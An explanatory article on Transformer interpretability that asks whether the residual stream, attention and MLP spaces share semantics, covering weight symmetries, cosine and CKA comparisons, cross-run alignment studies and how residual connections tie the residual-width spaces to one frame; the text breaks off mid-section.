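# Do the representation spaces inside a Transformer share semantics? The role of residual connections

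## What are the representation spaces in a Transformer, and when do two of them share semantics?

A Transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and patches of an image in a vision model. Nearly all of today's large language models are Transformers. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), then changes this vector step by step until the last version yields an output, such as a guess at the next word. Along the way, it also computes many other vectors that are each used in only one step. Each point in the computation that produces a vector is a node, and the vectors that can occur at a node make up its representation space.

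These vectors encode the information the network has computed about its input, for instance that a noun is plural or that a sentence is in French. A property encoded this way is called a feature, and it usually corresponds to a direction in the space. Researchers who study a network's internals want to know whether the direction for "plural" at one node also represents "plural" at another. If it does, they can reuse what they learned at the first node instead of interpreting every space separately.

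Most Transformers have residual connections, which add the result of each step to the step's input vector. This restricts how far the spaces before and after the step can differ. Training alone gives little reason for two spaces inside a network to use the same code, because it scores only the network's outputs. How much residual connections restrict the spaces depends on the network's layout and on what "the same code" means.

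### One vector's way through a layer

Llama-2-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, has a hidden size (d) of 4,096, which means that each token position carries a vector of 4,096 numbers through the whole network. The first vector at each position, x₀, comes from a table with one row per token in the vocabulary. It then passes through 32 layers that have the same layout but different weights.

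A layer begins by normalising a copy of x₀, which means that it rescales the copy to a standard size. From this copy the attention step computes new vectors in 32 separate units, the heads. In each head, three weight matrices turn the copy into a query, a key and a value of 128 numbers each. The head takes the dot product of the query at the current position with the keys at this position and all earlier ones. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head averages the values with those weights. One more matrix converts the averages from all the heads into a single vector of length 4,096, and the layer adds this vector to x₀:

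x₁ = x₀ + Attention(Norm(x₀))

The second half of the layer has the same shape. The layer normalises a copy of x₁ and passes it to a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which expands it to a hidden vector of 11,008 numbers, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result to 4,096 numbers again. Then comes the second addition:

x₂ = x₁ + MLP(Norm(x₁))

Engineers call this layout "pre-norm" because the normalisation comes before attention and before the MLP. The normalisation affects only the copy that goes into the computation, while x₀ and x₁ enter the sums unscaled. A block is an attention or MLP step together with the residual connection around it, so a layer has two blocks. The residual stream is the sequence x₀, x₁, x₂, … at one position. Read matrices take their input from the stream, and write matrices produce the output that the block adds to it. Some papers use a larger unit. *Tracing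 Representation Progression* (Jiang, Zhou and Zhu, 2024) writes a whole layer as one update, H⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = H⁽ˡ⁾ + f(H⁽ˡ⁾), where f contains both attention and the MLP.

The 2021 post *Hard-Coding Neural Computation*, by the pseudonymous author MadHatter, gives an example small enough to follow by hand. MadHatter set the weights of small Transformers without any training and, to keep track of them, labeled every axis of the vector space with a name such as "noun" or "verb". These named axes are called "semes", a word from semiotics. One attention head checks whether an adjective has a noun to modify, as "red" does in "She saw a red apple" but not in "She saw a red".

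The word "red" enters this head with the value 1 on the axes "red" and "adjective", and "apple" enters with 1 on "apple", "noun" and "singular". The head's query matrix maps "adjective" to an axis x1 of a small separate space, and its key matrix maps "noun" to the same axis, so the query of "red" and the key of "apple" have a dot product of 1. All other scores for "red" are zero. MadHatter multiplies the scores by a large constant before the softmax, so nearly all the weight falls on "apple". (In this network, unlike Llama, a word can attend to later words.) "Apple" supplies the vector "licensed", which the residual connection adds to the original vector for "red". "Red" therefore leaves the block with "red", "adjective" and "licensed", with the first two still on their original axes.

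### How many spaces there are

The number of representation spaces depends on what we count. A reasonable convention counts the residual stream after the initial lookup and after every addition, the query, key and value of every head, and the hidden vector of every MLP. It excludes the normalised copies, which are rescaled versions of vectors already counted, and the averages inside the heads, which lie in the value spaces. It also excludes each block's output before it is added to the residual stream, and the attention scores, whose number varies with the length of the text. Llama's MLPs compute two vectors of 11,008 numbers and multiply them coordinate by coordinate, and the convention counts only the product as the hidden vector.

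| Spaces in Llama-2-7B | How many | Length of each vector | Numbers per token position |
|---|---|---|---|
| States of the residual stream | 1 + 2 × 32 = 65 | 4,096 | 266,240 |
| Queries, keys and values | 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 | 128 | 393,216 |
| Hidden vectors of the MLPs | 32 | 11,008 | 352,256 |
| Total | 3,169 | | 1,011,712 |

The 65 residual-width spaces, whose vectors have length d and lie on the residual stream, make up about 2 per cent of the spaces but about a quarter of the numbers. (The coarser notation of Jiang and colleagues, with one state per layer, would give 33.) The other 3,104 spaces are inner spaces, and no residual connection adds a vector from one of them to a vector from another. This is only partly because their sizes differ. All the queries, keys and values in Llama-2-7B have 128 numbers, so a query from layer 3 could be added to a value from layer 20, but the network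 never does this. An argument from residual connections therefore applies directly to the 65 residual-width spaces and at most indirectly to the rest.

### Three grades of shared semantics

"The two spaces have the same semantics" can mean at least three things, some much stronger than others. Suppose a space has only two axes, and the network uses the first to record whether a word is plural and the second to record whether it is French. Then "cats" is at (1, 0), the French singular "chat" is at (0, 1), and "chats" is at (1, 1).

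The strongest claim about a second space is that it shares coordinates with the first, meaning that each axis represents the same thing in both. If "cats" is at (1, 0) in the first space, it is also at (1, 0) in the second, and anyone who knows what the axes represent in one space can label them in the other.

Shared directions are a weaker requirement than shared axes, because individual axes need not mean anything. Both spaces might represent "plural" along (0.6, 0.8) and "French" along (−0.8, 0.6), which puts "chats" at (−0.2, 1.4) in each. The first coordinate mixes the two facts and is uninformative by itself, but in both spaces the dot product with (0.6, 0.8) is still 1 for "cats" and "chats" and 0 for "chat". A researcher can therefore find the "plural" direction in one space and use it unchanged in the other.

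When two spaces share only information, they contain the same facts, but a suitable map is needed to recover them. Suppose the first space keeps its original layout and the second is that layout rotated by a quarter turn, which moves every point (a, b) to (−b, a). "Cats" now lies at (0, 1), where the first space has "chat", so a reader who relied on the old directions would mistake an English plural for a French singular. Rotating the second space back recovers everything. The two spaces differ in their frame, the basis in which a space's vectors are written, which some papers call the "gauge".

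The strength of this last grade depends on which maps we allow. If we allow any function, two spaces share information whenever different inputs get different vectors in both, which tells us almost nothing about how the network stores that information. Researchers therefore usually allow only linear maps. Each of the three grades can also hold for some features and fail for others. For example, two spaces might have the same direction for "plural" but different directions for "French".

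MadHatter's adjective head shows that two spaces can be closely connected without sharing semantics. The head takes the dot product of its queries and keys, so their axes must line up. But the axis x1 means "adjective" in the query space and "noun" in the key space, and the head works because of this difference.

### How to detect a rotated code

In a trained network nobody knows the names of the axes in advance, so researchers start by comparing the vectors that the same inputs produce at two nodes. A common measure is cosine similarity. For one input with the vector h in the first space and h′ in the second, it is

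cos(h, h′) = ⟨h, h′⟩ / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖),

the dot product divided by the two lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Clearly this depends on the frames. Rotating both spaces together changes nothing, but rotating only the second replaces ⟨h, h′⟩ with ⟨h, Rh′⟩, where R is the rotation, and that can be almost any number between the extremes. In the example of the quarter turn, "cats" goes from a cosine of 1 to a cosine of 0, although the second space records the same facts as before.

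Centered kernel alignment (CKA) avoids this dependence by never comparing a vector in one space with a vector in the other. Put the vectors for N inputs side by side as the columns of a matrix Z for the first space and Z′ for the second, after subtracting the mean from each. The product ZᵀZ is then an N × N table with the dot product of every pair of inputs within the first space, and Z′ᵀZ′ is the same for the second. In its linear version, which Jiang and colleagues use, CKA measures how well the two tables agree:

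CKA = trace(Z′ᵀZ′ · ZᵀZ) / (‖ZZᵀ‖ ‖Z′Z′ᵀ‖),

where the bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. If R rotates the second space, its table becomes (RZ′)ᵀ(RZ′) = Z′ᵀRᵀRZ′. For a rotation RᵀR is the identity matrix, so the table is the same as before, and so is the score. The vectors in the two spaces do not even need to have the same length, which a cosine requires.

We can check how the two measures behave together using four inputs that lie at (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) in the first space.

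| Second space | Positions of the four inputs | Average cosine | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same code | (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| Quarter turn | (0, 2), (0, −2), (−1, 0), (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| A different fact | (1, 0), (1, 0), (−1, 0), (−1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Same directions, other lengths | (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 4), (0, −4) | 1 | 0.30 |

A low cosine alone does not distinguish the second row from the third. If the second space holds a rotated version of the first, the cosine should be low and the CKA high.

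The remaining rows show why neither number should be overinterpreted. In the last row, each input has exactly the same direction in both spaces, but CKA falls to 0.30 because the second pair of inputs has become much longer than the first and dominates the table. CKA ignores rotations and uniform changes of scale, but not stretching along one direction, so a linear map may recover everything even where CKA is low. In the third row, the second space records only which pair an input belongs to. No linear map can extract this from the first space, because the two members of each pair lie on opposite sides of the origin, but squaring the first coordinate is enough. Two spaces with a CKA of zero can therefore still share information that a nonlinear map can recover.

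Jiang and colleagues applied both measures to DeiT-S, a small vision Transformer whose vectors have 384 numbers in every layer. They trained it from scratch on two sets of labelled images, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K, and compared each layer's vectors with those of the last layer. They first subtracted the mean over all the samples. Without this step, a large offset common to every vector would push all the cosines towards 1. The average cosine followed CKA closely from layer to layer. From this they conclude that there is little or no rotation between the layers, and they attribute this to the residual connections.

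The inference is reasonable, because a strong rotation would have lowered the cosine without changing CKA, but it has two weaknesses. First, the cosines between distant layers were close to zero, so the case against rotation there depends on CKA having fallen too, which would mean the vectors had changed in some other way. Second, showing that residual connections are the cause would require a comparable network without them. Earlier in the paper, the authors write more carefully that features "may have no or less rotation ambiguity" because of the residual connection.

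### Where the claim comes from

The claim that residual connections tie these spaces together appeared three years before that paper, in an informal exchange under MadHatter's post on hand-made weights, dated 13 December 2021 (LessWrong, 2021). MadHatter had used the same list of names for the axes of the residual stream and the axes of the MLP's hidden layer. A commenter objected to this notation and asked what justified it.

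The objection concerned a fruit example with the input axes "apple", "banana", "cherry", "durian", "yum" and "yuck", in which the MLP should produce "yum" if there is an apple or a banana. MadHatter's hidden layer has a coordinate also called "yum", with the value ReLU(apple + banana − 1), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This value is 1 only if both fruits are present. The second matrix subtracts it from the sum of apple and banana so that two fruits do not count double. The hidden "yum" therefore means "apple and banana together", and a larger value of it makes the output on the real "yum" axis smaller. The commenter pointed out that the label is copied from the axis at the same position in the list and is not based on what goes into the coordinate or what comes out of it. The commenter also noted that a Transformer's hidden layer is typically four times as wide as its input,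 so there would not be enough names, and that three hidden coordinates would be enough for the fruit example.

MadHatter largely conceded the point, replying that a Transformer has as many "encoding spaces" as computational nodes and that there is "little incentive to use the same semantics for any two of the spaces". But MadHatter added that residual connections provide "a little bit of an incentive", since they "will (I think?) kind of tie the semantics" of the spaces that have the hidden size. For hidden layers, MadHatter had sometimes found it better to use anonymous names such as x1, x2 and x3.

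The reply also holds that the hidden layer of an MLP cannot use the same basis as the residual stream, even in theory, because it is wider. This is true, since a basis must have as many members as its space has dimensions, but it only rules out a complete one-to-one match. A hidden layer four times as wide still has room for a copy of every axis of the stream and more, even if ReLU means that each axis needs two coordinates, one for positive values and one for negative. MadHatter's fruit example itself copies "apple" and "banana" into the hidden layer under their own names, and the names are correct there.

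More importantly, the reply doesn't specify how strong a form of sharing the residual connections are supposed to produce. MadHatter suggests in the post that syntactic semes such as "noun" are best thought of as perpendicular axes, while semantic semes such as "cat" are more like arbitrary directions, which may outnumber the dimensions of the space. A tie between two spaces would mean shared coordinates if semes are axes, but only shared directions if they are arbitrary directions. The phrase "kind of tie" could describe either of these, or just a loose resemblance.

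MadHatter also had no measurements on trained networks. The hand-made models translated a toy collection of about 150 English sentences into French, judged the grammar of a couple of hundred and scored the sentiment of a few more. Someone who picks weights by hand has good reason to keep the names constant from one layer to the next. MadHatter acknowledged a "potentially huge gap" between the uses a person can think of for a hidden layer and those that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, can find. A commenter on *Teaser* had run into such a gap after writing weights by hand for a network that had to find its way around a grid. The hand-made network chose the best action every time, but gradient descent later arrived at a very different algorithm for the same task. One reason was that the hand-made network gave the available actions nearly equal scores, while the training loss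 favoured scores that were further apart, even though this didn't change which action was best.

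## Why does training leave separate spaces free to use different codes?

MadHatter offered no argument for the claim that training gives little incentive to use the same code in two spaces. A short argument for it is easiest to follow in a network without residual connections.

### Rewriting a hidden code

Consider a network that consists of two matrices. W₁ turns an input x into a hidden vector W₁x, and W₂ turns the hidden vector into the output W₂W₁x. Now take any invertible matrix R, which means any linear change that another matrix, R⁻¹, can undo. Since R⁻¹R is the identity,

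W₂W₁ = (W₂R⁻¹)(RW₁).

A network with the matrices RW₁ and W₂R⁻¹ therefore has the same output as the original for every input, although its hidden vector is R times the original one. The loss is also the same, because it depends only on the outputs. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys many such function-preserving changes, and this is its simplest example.

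To see it in numbers, let R be the quarter turn used earlier, which moves (a, b) to (−b, a).

| | Original network | After the quarter turn |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of the first matrix | (2, 0) and (0, 1) | (0, −1) and (2, 0) |
| Rows of the second matrix | (1, 1) and (0, 1) | (−1, 1) and (−1, 0) |
| Hidden vector for the input (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| Output for the input (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |

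The first hidden coordinate is twice the first input in the original network, but minus the second input in the turned one. The outputs would still be the same if R stretched the hidden space a thousandfold along one direction instead of rotating it.

Practical networks put a nonlinear function between the matrices, which removes most of the freedom. Suppose a ReLU acts on the hidden vector. In the original network, the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0) have the hidden vectors (2, 1) and (2, 0), which the ReLU does not change because they contain no negative numbers. In the turned network, the hidden vectors are (−1, 2) and (0, 2), and the ReLU maps both to (0, 2). The original network gives the two inputs different outputs, and no second matrix can produce different outputs from the same vector.

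Some changes do survive. We can swap two hidden units if we also swap the matching columns of W₂, because the ReLU acts on each coordinate separately and identically. We can also multiply a unit's incoming weights by 3 and divide its outgoing weights by 3, since ReLU(3z) = 3·ReLU(z). The factor must be positive, because ReLU(−z) is not −ReLU(z). Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, prove that the only linear changes that pass through a ReLU layer are permutations combined with positive rescalings. Only permutations pass through a sigmoid, while tanh also permits changes of sign, as Zhao and colleagues note.

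Godfrey and colleagues tested the theorem on a five-layer image classifier without residual connections. They changed the weights leading into one layer, using either a random permutation with rescaling or a random rotation, then froze everything up to that layer and retrained the rest for 50 epochs. The network lost much less accuracy after the permutation than after the rotation, which is the expected result if later weights can compensate only for changes that pass through the ReLU.

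So a ReLU layer does have special axes, its individual units. But training doesn't determine which unit has which role, and this alone is enough to prevent shared coordinates. If two hidden layers used the same features in a different order, axis 17 would represent a different feature in each, and the loss would be no higher.

### The freedoms inside a Transformer

A Transformer's MLPs apply an activation function to each hidden coordinate, but its attention heads apply none to the queries, keys or values. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*, point out that attention therefore permits far more than permutations. A head uses its queries and keys only in dot products. If W_Q and W_K are its query and key matrices, then for any invertible matrix A

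(W_Q x)ᵀ(W_K y) = (A W_Q x)ᵀ(A⁻ᵀ W_K y),

where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A, transposed. The attention scores are the same on both sides, so the softmax and everything after it are the same as well. Zhang and colleagues state this for rotations, for which A⁻ᵀ equals A, and *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) gives the general version.

The values have a similar freedom. A head averages them and multiplies the average by an output matrix W_O. Because averaging is linear, we can replace W_V with SW_V and W_O with W_OS⁻¹ for any invertible S without changing the head's output, as in the network of two matrices. The order of the heads doesn't affect the layer's output either, because the layer sums their contributions.

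These changes can be made in each head independently. In *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, van Nierop (2024) uses this to count the directions in weight space that leave the model's function unchanged. The 2019 language model GPT-2 has 12 layers of 12 heads, and every head permits two such changes, each an invertible 64 × 64 matrix. That makes 2 × 12 × 12 × 64² = 1,179,648 independent directions, about 1 per cent of the model's 117 million parameters.

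Many recent models, including Llama, have less freedom because they use rotary position encoding, which groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates every pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. A change of frame must not interfere with these rotations. According to Bento and Seabra (2026), in *GaugeQuant*, the only rotations that meet this condition are those that turn each pair within its own plane. For a head in Llama-2-7B, this leaves 64 free angles, whereas an arbitrary rotation in 128 dimensions has 8,128. Van Nierop's count for the original LLaMA is too high because it omits rotary encoding. The restriction does not apply to the values, which rotary encoding leaves unchanged. However, in models where several query heads share one set of values, those heads must also share any change of frame for the values.

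Llama's gated MLPs apply an activation function to one of two vectors, then multiply the two coordinate by coordinate. Neither operation is compatible with a rotation. Reordering the neurons is still harmless. Rescaling is too, even by a negative factor, but only for the vector that does not pass through the activation function.

| Inner space | ReLU MLP, no rotary encoding | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
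| MLP hidden layer | Any order of neurons, positive rescaling | Any order of neurons, rescaling by any number except zero |
| Queries and keys of a head | Any invertible change, with the matching inverse on the other side | One rotation and one scale for each of the 64 pairs |
| Values of a head | Any invertible change | Any invertible change |
| Heads of a layer | Any order | Any order |

Bento and Seabra also used the remaining freedom. They briefly continued training Llama-2-7B while learning rotations for its value spaces and MLP hidden layers. The weights can absorb the value rotations completely, but an MLP rotation requires an extra multiplication whenever the model runs. At 16-bit precision, the perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 4.08 both with and without the rotations, as the algebra predicts. After the weights were rounded to 4 bits, it was 5.45 with the rotations and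 13.22 without, because rounding acts on each coordinate separately and its effect therefore depends on the choice of axes. These values are rough and come from a single stretch of 2,048 tokens.

### What settles the code, if the loss does not

The loss does not favour any one of these codes, because it is constant along a function-preserving change. If the change is continuous, the slope of the loss in that direction is zero, so the gradient has no component along it. *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (2025) concludes that under gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, the weights move at right angles to every such direction throughout training.

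A network with one hidden unit shows how initialisation can determine the code that training produces. Let the output be w₂w₁x, and suppose the task requires w₂w₁ = 2. One network starts at w₁ = 1.75 and w₂ = 0.25, and another starts with these values swapped, so both initially compute the same function. The gradient of the loss with respect to each weight is the other weight times a shared factor, so gradient flow keeps w₁² − w₂² constant. This difference is 3 in the first network and −3 in the second, so they end at (w₁, w₂) = (2, 1) and (1, 2). Both now double their input, but an input of 1 gives a hidden value of 2 in the first network and 1 in the second, solely because they were initialised differently. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) describes the general pattern, in which a rescaling symmetry confines the weights to a hyperbola.

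The result is weaker for rotations. *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* (2022) shows that the quantity derived for a rotation by the same argument is always zero, so it does not distinguish one orientation from another. A hidden code may well rotate during training as a by-product of what the network learns, but no orientation has a lower loss than the others.

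Actual training also takes steps of finite size. In the example, a step moves (w₁, w₂) to (w₁ + aw₂, w₂ + aw₁) for some small number a, which multiplies w₁² − w₂² by 1 − a². With large steps, the influence of the starting point therefore slowly fades. *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (2026) examines which conservation laws still hold when the steps are so large that the weights oscillate. Optimisers such as Adam adjust the step separately for each parameter and need not move at right angles to the flat directions. A network's final code therefore depends on its initialisation, the step size and the optimiser. But none of these involves comparing one space with another, so there is no reason to expect two spaces to end up with the same code.

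Weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, reduces this freedom but does not remove it. Among all pairs with w₂w₁ = 2, it favours weights of equal size, so it would pull both example networks towards w₁ = w₂ = √2 and remove the difference between them. However, a rotation does not change the sum of squares, and Bento and Seabra conclude that weight decay narrows the continuous freedom from all invertible changes to rotations and reflections. This narrowing happens within each space and does not align one space with another, because the penalty has a separate term for each weight and no term is smaller when the axes of two spaces agree.

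These arguments show only that training doesn't push separate spaces to use the same code, not that it pushes them to use different ones. In a large space, the codes will usually differ anyway. The cosine between two random directions in 128 dimensions is typically about 0.09 in size (1/√128), so codes that arise independently will almost never align. When training does push codes to differ, it is because the task requires it. For example, MadHatter's adjective head would match adjectives with each other if its queries and keys used the same code.

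### Naming a neuron by what it reads or what it writes

The task also keeps an MLP's hidden layer from sharing a basis with the residual stream. In the discussion under *Hard-Coding Neural Computation*, the commenter who objected to MadHatter's labels rewrote the fruit layer with only three neurons:

neuron 1 = ReLU(cherry + durian − 1)

neuron 2 = ReLU(apple + banana − 1)

neuron 3 = ReLU(apple + banana)

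The output on the "yum" axis is neuron 3 minus neuron 2, and the output on "yuck" is neuron 1. (The commenter put a minus sign in front of neuron 1, but MadHatter's matrix has a plus there.)

| Fruits present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 0 | 0 | 1 | yum |
| banana | 0 | 0 | 1 | yum |
| apple and banana | 0 | 1 | 2 | yum |
| cherry | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
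| cherry and durian | 1 | 0 | 0 | yuck |

An apple and a banana have the same hidden vector, and a cherry has the same hidden vector as no fruit. No map, linear or otherwise, can recover from this layer which of these fruits was present. For such facts, the hidden layer and the stream share no information, so they can't share directions or coordinates either.

Adding copies of the input axes to a wider layer would not give it the stream's basis either. The ReLU does nothing to a copied coordinate that is never negative, so a layer made only of such copies would just apply a linear map. The layer is useful because of neurons such as neuron 2, which respond to a combination of inputs and have no counterpart among the input axes. We also could not choose a better basis for the hidden layer afterwards, because the ReLU permits only reordering and rescaling.

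The example also suggests that hidden codes can differ in more ways than the listed exact symmetries allow. MadHatter's layer uses six hidden coordinates and the commenter's uses three, yet both give the same output for every combination of fruits. No permutation or rescaling turns one into the other. They agree only because no input contains a negative amount of fruit. With apple at −1 and banana at 1, MadHatter's layer would give a "yum" of 1 and the commenter's would give 0. A training set also covers only some of the possible inputs, so two networks may agree on all of its inputs even if no function-preserving change turns one's hidden code into the other's.

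Neuron 2 reads "apple and banana together" but writes "less yum". Both descriptions are correct, and neither is the more obvious name for the neuron. In trained models, we can compare what a neuron reads with what it writes by taking the cosine between its input weights and its output weights, since both have the hidden size. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) did this for 12 language models in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. In the early-middle layers they found mostly neurons that write roughly the direction they read, and in later layers more that write its opposite. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) reports that almost all neurons that activate very frequently write nearly the opposite of what they read. But the cosines stay between about −0.8 and 0.8, so even the best-matched neurons in those models do not simply write back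 the direction they read.

### Separate training runs as a control

If nothing ties two spaces together, they should look like the spaces of two separately trained networks. Such networks have the same architecture and may have learned from the same data, but no matrix connects them.

Godfrey and colleagues made this comparison for image classifiers with ReLU layers. They joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, allowing only a permutation with positive rescaling in between. At most layers, accuracy fell surprisingly little, by less than about 10 per cent. But a general linear map in the same place did significantly better, so the units of one network are not just the units of the other reordered and rescaled.

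*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) proposes that separate training runs of a Transformer agree up to a rotation of the residual stream. McCann compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model with a hidden size of 512, each trained from a different random start. He trained a sparse autoencoder on one copy and applied it to the others. This auxiliary network learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each vector as a sum of a few of them. From the third layer onwards, its reconstructions for the other copies were on average worse than always guessing the mean vector. McCann then fitted the rotation that best maps one copy's vectors onto another's. With this correction, the same autoencoder recovered 85 to 99 per cent of the variance.

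The fitted rotations' average distance from the identity was 31.99, almost exactly the 32.00 predicted for random rotations in 512 dimensions. The nearest permutation was only slightly closer to them, at 29.6.

This is good evidence that the frames of the nine copies are unrelated, but weaker evidence that the codes are otherwise the same. A rotation fitted between two unrelated clouds of vectors would also look random. Recovered variance is also an easy test to pass. In a smaller model that McCann trained on bracket sequences, random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real vectors scored 0.94 to 0.98. A stricter test compares when individual dictionary features are active. Between copies of Pythia, the average correlation rose from nearly zero to between 0.25 and 0.44 after the rotation, well short of a full match.

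McCann also trained an autoencoder on each copy, and most of their dictionary directions matched across copies without any rotation, with an average cosine above 0.9. If the frames differ by a random rotation, the best match among a dictionary's 4,096 directions should have a cosine below 0.2. Starting the autoencoders from the same random weights might produce such close matches, but the rotation account alone does not explain them.

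Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, looked for a more literal correspondence, in which each coordinate of one model matches a single coordinate of the other, possibly with the opposite sign. The two models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, come from separate pretraining runs. Sweeney fitted several kinds of map between them on about 70,000 vectors and tested the maps on new vectors using R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always predicting the mean.

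| Map between the two models | R² on new data |
|---|---|
| None (coordinate 1 to coordinate 1, and so on) | −0.971 |
| Permutation | −0.742 |
| Permutation with changes of sign | −0.722 |
| Rotation | 0.146 |
| Regularised linear map | 0.467 |

No map that sends each axis of one space to an axis of the other works. Sweeney kept only the coordinates whose partner and sign stayed the same across encyclopedia text, maths problems and code. This left 15 of 1,536 coordinates for the pair in the table, 28 of 896 for a smaller Qwen pair and 10 of 2,048 for two versions of TinyLlama, which is between 0.5 and 3.1 per cent of the coordinates. These few matches seem to be real. In the smaller Qwen pair, Sweeney disturbed a coordinate in one model and its opposite-signed partner in the other, and the effects on the outputs had a correlation of 0.185, compared with −0.010 when Sweeney ignored the sign.

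Two runs can match under a rotation of whole vectors even when almost none of their individual coordinates match. A typical rotation turns each coordinate of one model into a mixture of all the coordinates of the other, so if two runs differ by such a rotation, matching them axis by axis has to fail. McCann's rotations are nearly as far from any permutation as from the identity, so they imply the failure that Sweeney observed.

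The two preprints agree less on how much a rotation achieves, since one reports an R² of 0.146 and the other 85 per cent of the variance. Part of this gap is surely due to the different measures. The models also differ in how they are related, as the copies of Pythia are repeats of one training recipe, while Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 are successive generations. Still, the linear map does about three times as well as the rotation in Sweeney's test, so a rotation is only part of the difference, at least between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5. Both preprints have a single author, and neither compares separate runs of models with more than about 1.5 billion parameters.

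Networks that share a starting point tend to use the same code, unlike networks trained separately. Sweeney found that models fine-tuned from the same base kept between 96 and 100 per cent of their coordinates in place. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B matched the model it descends from, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on every coordinate, but matched Qwen2-1.5B on only 0.2 per cent. We should expect this if the starting weights determine the code and nothing in later training pushes the network to replace it. The code can still change a lot over a full pretraining run. McCann found that, in one layer of one copy of Pythia, an autoencoder trained at step 3,000 no longer worked at step 143,000 until a rotation corrected for the change.

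Two layers of one network also start from separate random weights. Without a residual connection between them, we would expect them to differ about as much as two separate training runs do. Their axes and directions would be unrelated, and at best they would encode the same information in different coordinates. Even a moderate cosine similarity between two layers of the same network therefore needs an explanation.

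## What does a residual connection force the layers to share?

A residual connection adds two vectors, and the sum makes sense only if both use the same coordinate system. Suppose the residual stream holds (1, 0) and a block writes (0, 1), so the next state is (1, 1). The quarter turn from before moves (a, b) to (−b, a), and we can apply it to one of the two added vectors or to both.

| What we turn | Stream | Written vector | Sum |
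|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Only the written vector | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Only the stream | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Both | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 1) |

The last sum is the correct answer rotated by a quarter turn, so later blocks can use it if we rotate their read matrices too. The two partial changes damage the sum. For example, if we rotate only the written vector, it cancels the vector already in the stream, and no later matrix can recover either one.

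In the network of two matrices, we could rotate the hidden vector and adjust only the matrices on either side of it. A residual connection rules this out because it adds the rotated state into the next one, so every later state has to rotate as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier state, back to the first vector, which comes from the token table.

### One change of frame for the whole stream

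We can write a block as F(x) = W_out σ(W_in x), where W_in is its read matrix, W_out is its write matrix and σ stands for everything in between. (Normalisation needs separate treatment below.) Let Q be a rotation, so that QᵀQ is the identity. We rotate the state to Qx and replace W_in with W_inQᵀ and W_out with QW_out. The block now computes W_inQᵀQx = W_in x, exactly as before, and writes QF(x). *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the remaining step in one line:

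Qx + QF(x) = Q(x + F(x)).

The new state is the old one rotated by the same Q, and the argument repeats at the next block. For the whole network to compute the same function, every matrix that touches the stream has to change. Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, list them for a Transformer:

- the token table and, if the model has one, the table of position vectors
- the query, key and value matrices and the first MLP matrix, which read from the stream
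- the attention output matrix and the second MLP matrix, which write to it
- the final matrix, which turns the last state into scores for the next token.

All the layers must use the same rotation Q. This rotation doesn't change the vectors inside the heads and MLPs, so it has no effect on the coordinate frames of those inner spaces.

Now suppose we want the rotation Q before a block and a different rotation Q′ after it. The next state should be Q′x + Q′F(x). We can get the second term by using Q′W_out as the write matrix. But the identity path, the branch of the residual connection that carries x forward, delivers Qx instead of Q′x. It has no weights we could adjust to supply the difference, (Q′ − Q)x, so either Q′ equals Q or the block has to add the difference itself.

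A precise version of this tie predates MadHatter's remark by a year, although it concerned only the order of units in image classifiers. Tatro, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment*, wanted to connect two separately trained networks by a path of weights along which the loss remains low. They first reordered the units of one network to match those of the other. Their residual networks have the form

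X₍ₖ₊₁₎ = σ(W₍ₖ₊₁₎X₍ₖ₎) + X₍ₖ₋₁₎,

and they observe that layers k+1 and k−1 must use the same order, because the addition pairs unit 1 with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. Layer k has no such partner and can keep an order of its own. For a 32-layer network they therefore computed a separate reordering for each odd layer, but a single one for all the even layers within a residual block. The skip connection does not eliminate the symmetry, they write, but makes certain layers share it. They credit Orhan and Pitkow (2017) with an earlier study of how skip connections affect such symmetries.

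In *GradMetaNet*, Gelberg, Eitan and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to Transformers. They built a network that takes another network's gradients as input and is designed to work equally well however that other network orders its units. To achieve this, they treat all the residual-width spaces as a single space with one permutation, and give the heads and the MLP hidden layers their own permutations.

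### Why the addition is not enough by itself

In a linear network, a block can supply the missing vector exactly. Take the sum from the beginning and let the block's matrix W be the quarter turn itself, so that W(1, 0) = (0, 1). To turn the next state but not the current one, the block has to get from (1, 0) to (−1, 1), so it must write (−2, 1) instead of (0, 1). A matrix with the rows (−2, −1) and (1, −2) does this and gives the correctly turned sum for every other input too. In effect, the block subtracts the old vector, then adds both that vector and its own original contribution in the new frame.

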